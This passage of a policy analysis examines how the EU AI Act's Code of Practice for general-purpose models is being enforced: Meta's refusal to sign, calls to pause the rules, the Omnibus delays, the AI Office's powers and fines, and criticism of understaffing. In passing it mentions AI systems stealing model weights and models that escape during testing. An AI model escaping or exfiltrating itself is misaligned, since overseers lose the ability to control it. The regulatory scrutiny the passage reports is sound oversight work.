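The inferred duties are the hardest to classify. Article 55 doesn't mention a Framework, but Recital 114 gives "accountability and governance processes" as an example of how a provider might manage systemic risk. A company could manage risk without a document of that name, though it would need something similar to show the AI Office what it had done. The rule on unacceptable risks goes further beyond the Act's text, which doesn't expressly forbid a provider to release a dangerous model. But a duty to mitigate risks would mean little if a company could identify an intolerable danger, reduce it slightly and proceed.

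The Model Report falls between the two groups. Annex XI already requires providers of these models to document their evaluation strategies and results, and they must hand over that documentation when the AI Office asks. The Code requires them to send their reasons for release by a fixed date, without being asked. This is a significant advantage for a regulator with few staff, but it places an obligation on developers that the Act doesn't impose.

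Kaplan was therefore right that some measures go beyond the Act. "Far beyond" fairly describes the duties concerning outside evaluators and researchers, which change who may examine a model. It is an exaggeration for the rest, much of which turns a general duty into dates, documents and procedures, as a code is supposed to do. Article 56 also required the Code to cover "at least" the duties in Articles 53 and 55, so lawmakers allowed for additions, as long as companies could refuse them.

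Meta can reply that refusing to sign doesn't protect it from the Code's additions. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested that non-signatories could compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. If the AI Office treats every gap as a probable breach, the voluntary Code becomes the standard for everyone. Meta's objection would then be a good one, particularly on outside evaluation, where a recital supports it.

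It still doesn't explain why Meta refused all three chapters. The Transparency chapter mostly follows the Act's own lists of documentation, and a company can sign one chapter alone. In 2025 Meta was known mainly for open models, which are difficult to monitor or withdraw after release, and this may have influenced its decision. It may also have wanted to avoid endorsing rules that it hoped politicians would weaken.

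### The calls to stop the clock

Like Kaplan, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, were unhappy with EU regulation. In an open letter to the Commission on 3 July 2025, a week before the final Code appeared, they called it "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex" and asked for a two-year pause, or "clock-stop", before the Act's main duties began. The pause would have covered general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems.

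Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, replied the next day: "There is no grace period. There is no pause."

The companies' complaint about timing was reasonable, since the final Code left them 23 days to study and apply it before the duties began. But the Commission couldn't impose fines for another year, so in practice companies had almost thirteen months to prepare. Most of the letter's signatories used AI or built it into products rather than developing general-purpose models, so the rules for high-risk systems mattered more to them. Mistral, which did develop such models, asked for the pause but then signed the Code.

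They later got a delay for those systems. Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) reports that the Omnibus moved the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027, and those for systems inside regulated products to August 2028. The European Union explained in the law's recitals that late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities had made compliance harder than expected. That reason applies less to general-purpose models, which already had a Code and a regulator, and the Omnibus did not postpone the rules for them.

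Human rights and consumer groups opposed even the partial delay. In Amnesty International's *Safeguard the AI Act*, an open letter from the first half of 2026, they complained that the Commission's proposal went "far beyond" the technical changes it was supposed to contain, and that the Commission had not followed basic democratic procedures. The complaint about content is fair, since postponing safeguards for more than a year affects the people they protect, but it has little direct bearing on the Code, whose deadlines did not change.

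The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), a letter published on 15 October, called the first Omnibus "a welcome start" but urged the EU to go further. Its 59 signatories, from business, science and technology, asked for "binding simplification" of the EU's digital rules, more investment and legal certainty about reusing public data. They accepted that Europe must protect safety and fundamental rights. They didn't single out the Code when asking for simplification, so the letter is weak evidence that they wanted to change any particular measure.

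### What the AI Office can do to a company

Yicai lists the articles behind the AI Office's enforcement powers.

| Power | Article | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | 91 | Demanding documents and answers |
| Evaluate a model | 92 | Testing it, with access from the provider |
| Request measures | 93 | Telling a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw a model |
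| Impose a fine | 101 | Penalising infringements and failures to cooperate |

The articles form a rough sequence. The AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance if the documents it has received are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the Scientific Panel. It can appoint independent experts to do the testing. Before it requests measures, it may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers adequate commitments on a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A company that hasn't signed the Code could therefore still end up with binding commitments.

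The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The 3% limit is the higher one for developers with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €20 million, the limit is €15 million, or three-quarters of a year's sales. Meta's revenue was about $200 billion in 2025, so its limit would be around $6 billion.

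These are maximums, and the Act requires fines to be proportionate. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Losing access to the EU market could cost a large developer more than the fine. Cutting off access is also harder for the Commission than imposing a fine, because it would also hurt the businesses and public bodies that depend on the developer's model.

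The AI Office has also made it easier for others to report problems. Yicai describes a complaint tool open to any person or organisation and a confidential whistleblower channel, besides the one for downstream providers. These give the Office evidence that companies didn't choose to provide. They could be especially useful for promises that are hard to check from public information, such as the promise not to retaliate against employees.

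### The first requests for information

The AI Office's first formal requests, dated 24 August 2026, were titled "Simple request for information", though Mätzler says they were less simple than the title suggests. Only providers of models with systemic risk received questions on safety and security.

Commissioner Virkkunen described the safety questions to Euractiv. They covered:

- cybersecurity and the physical protection of models, including how companies prevent people or AI from stealing them
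- how much access companies give to outside evaluators
- what companies do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

All of these correspond to promises in the Code, but the Act supports some more strongly than others. Article 55 expressly requires cybersecurity, including for physical infrastructure, so a poor answer on security could lead directly to a finding of infringement. Monitoring follows fairly naturally from the duty to mitigate risks. The questions about outsiders have the weakest basis, since a company that hasn't signed the Code can reply that it relies on internal tests.

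Virkkunen didn't name the recipients of the safety requests, but she said the requests had not gone to every provider because the Commission had already been in close contact with some. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had heard from the Commission. We therefore can't tell whether signatories received fewer questions. Companies in the taskforce had more opportunities for close contact, but a company could also have talked to the Office without signing.

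### How companies outside the Code fare

The Commission warned in its 2025 guidelines that companies that don't sign the Code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. It told signatories it would focus on whether they follow the Code. This is a sensible way to use a small staff, provided that signing affects how the Office checks a company and not how strictly it judges the results.

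Mätzler's account gives some reason for concern. He writes that the requests show that the Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way", but the Act requires providers that have not signed to comply with Articles 53 and 55, not the chapters. The difference is small for documentation but significant for outside evaluation, which is only in the chapters. Mätzler's wording may just be a lawyer's shorthand, since the Commission's own page on the Code refers to obligations under the Act.

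The copyright requests reached some companies outside the Code. The Commission lists only 22 signatories, including xAI, so at least nine of the more than 30 recipients had not signed any part of the Code. But signing does not guarantee good compliance. By the AI Accountability Lab's provisional count, Google and Anthropic were further behind with their training-content summaries than Meta and xAI. This is only one measure, but it is a reason for the Office to check whether signatories keep their promises.

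### Complaints that enforcement is too weak

The sharpest criticism since August has come from politicians and safety organisations. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, considers enforcement "not on the level" he would like and the Commission's working methods unsuited to such a fast-moving technology. Voss is criticising a Commission led by a member of his own party, Ursula von der Leyen.

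According to Yicai, Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post. The Commission contradicts this, saying that OpenAI had given an earlier warning. Benifei's wider argument that the Office should use its powers more actively doesn't depend on how the EU learned of the attack.

Staffing is the most concrete problem. Stan counted 36 people in the evaluation unit in July. According to a New York Times report that Uuk summarises, the AI safety unit had about 40 by late September, though the two figures may not cover exactly the same staff. If the unit dealt only with the twelve developers that Epoch AI linked to models above 10^25 operations, it would have about three people for each. Each developer may have several models to document and far more staff to argue with the Office.

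The Omnibus could make the shortage worse because it also gives the AI Office more work. The Office now supervises many AI systems that companies build on their own models, and AI systems in very large online platforms or search engines. According to a recital, the Office should have adequate money and technical resources and enough permanent expert staff, but this is "without prejudice" to the EU's budget negotiations, so it doesn't guarantee any new posts.

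In November The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain addressed their open letter to the European Council, where the heads of the EU's national governments meet. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary, they asked for full enforcement of the Act and the Code, and for the Commission to be prepared to move from requests to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the capacity to verify developers' claims, and EU support for an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada had proposed.

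National leaders can't order the AI Office to fine a particular company, and shouldn't be able to. But they can influence its budget, so verification is the most practical of these requests. The letter calls for full enforcement of the Code, but the Commission enforces the Act and can't fine a company for breaking the Code alone. It is reasonable to expect the Office to follow up weak answers, but it has to build a case before it can demand withdrawals or impose fines.

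By early December, a little over three months after the first requests, the Commission had announced no fine under the new powers. That isn't unusually slow compared with the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later. The critics reply that AI models change much faster than social networks, so a decision after two years might concern a model that nobody uses any more. Some cases also raise legal problems that more staff wouldn't solve. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes one such problem, the legal doubt about models that escape during testing.

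### Complaints that the rules are a burden

Developers complain more about uncertainty than about the size of the fines. They don't know how the AI Office will judge the risk limits that the Code lets them choose, or whether companies that don't sign must match measures that aren't in the Act. They can also argue that the EU is unusual, because *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found no binding requirement for developers to evaluate models in the other nineteen jurisdictions it examined. But the study left out the United States and China, so it doesn't cover California's rules for large developers.

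Anton Leicht, whose criticism the study reports, considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. He argues that the Act's repeated delays and the US government's opposition leave Europe little room to constrain companies based elsewhere, and that governments should concentrate on how people use AI. His point about delays applies less to the Code than to the rest of the Act, since the duties for general-purpose models began on schedule. But the political risk is real, as von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to strengthen regulation, according to the New York Times report, partly because of the economic and geopolitical harm if other countries didn't follow.

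The two sets of complaints overlap because a short-staffed regulator also costs developers money. A company that contests its model's classification has to keep doing the safety work until the Commission decides. With more experts, the Office could decide such cases sooner and tell companies which alternatives to the Code it accepts. It could also investigate companies more thoroughly, which developers would be less likely to welcome.
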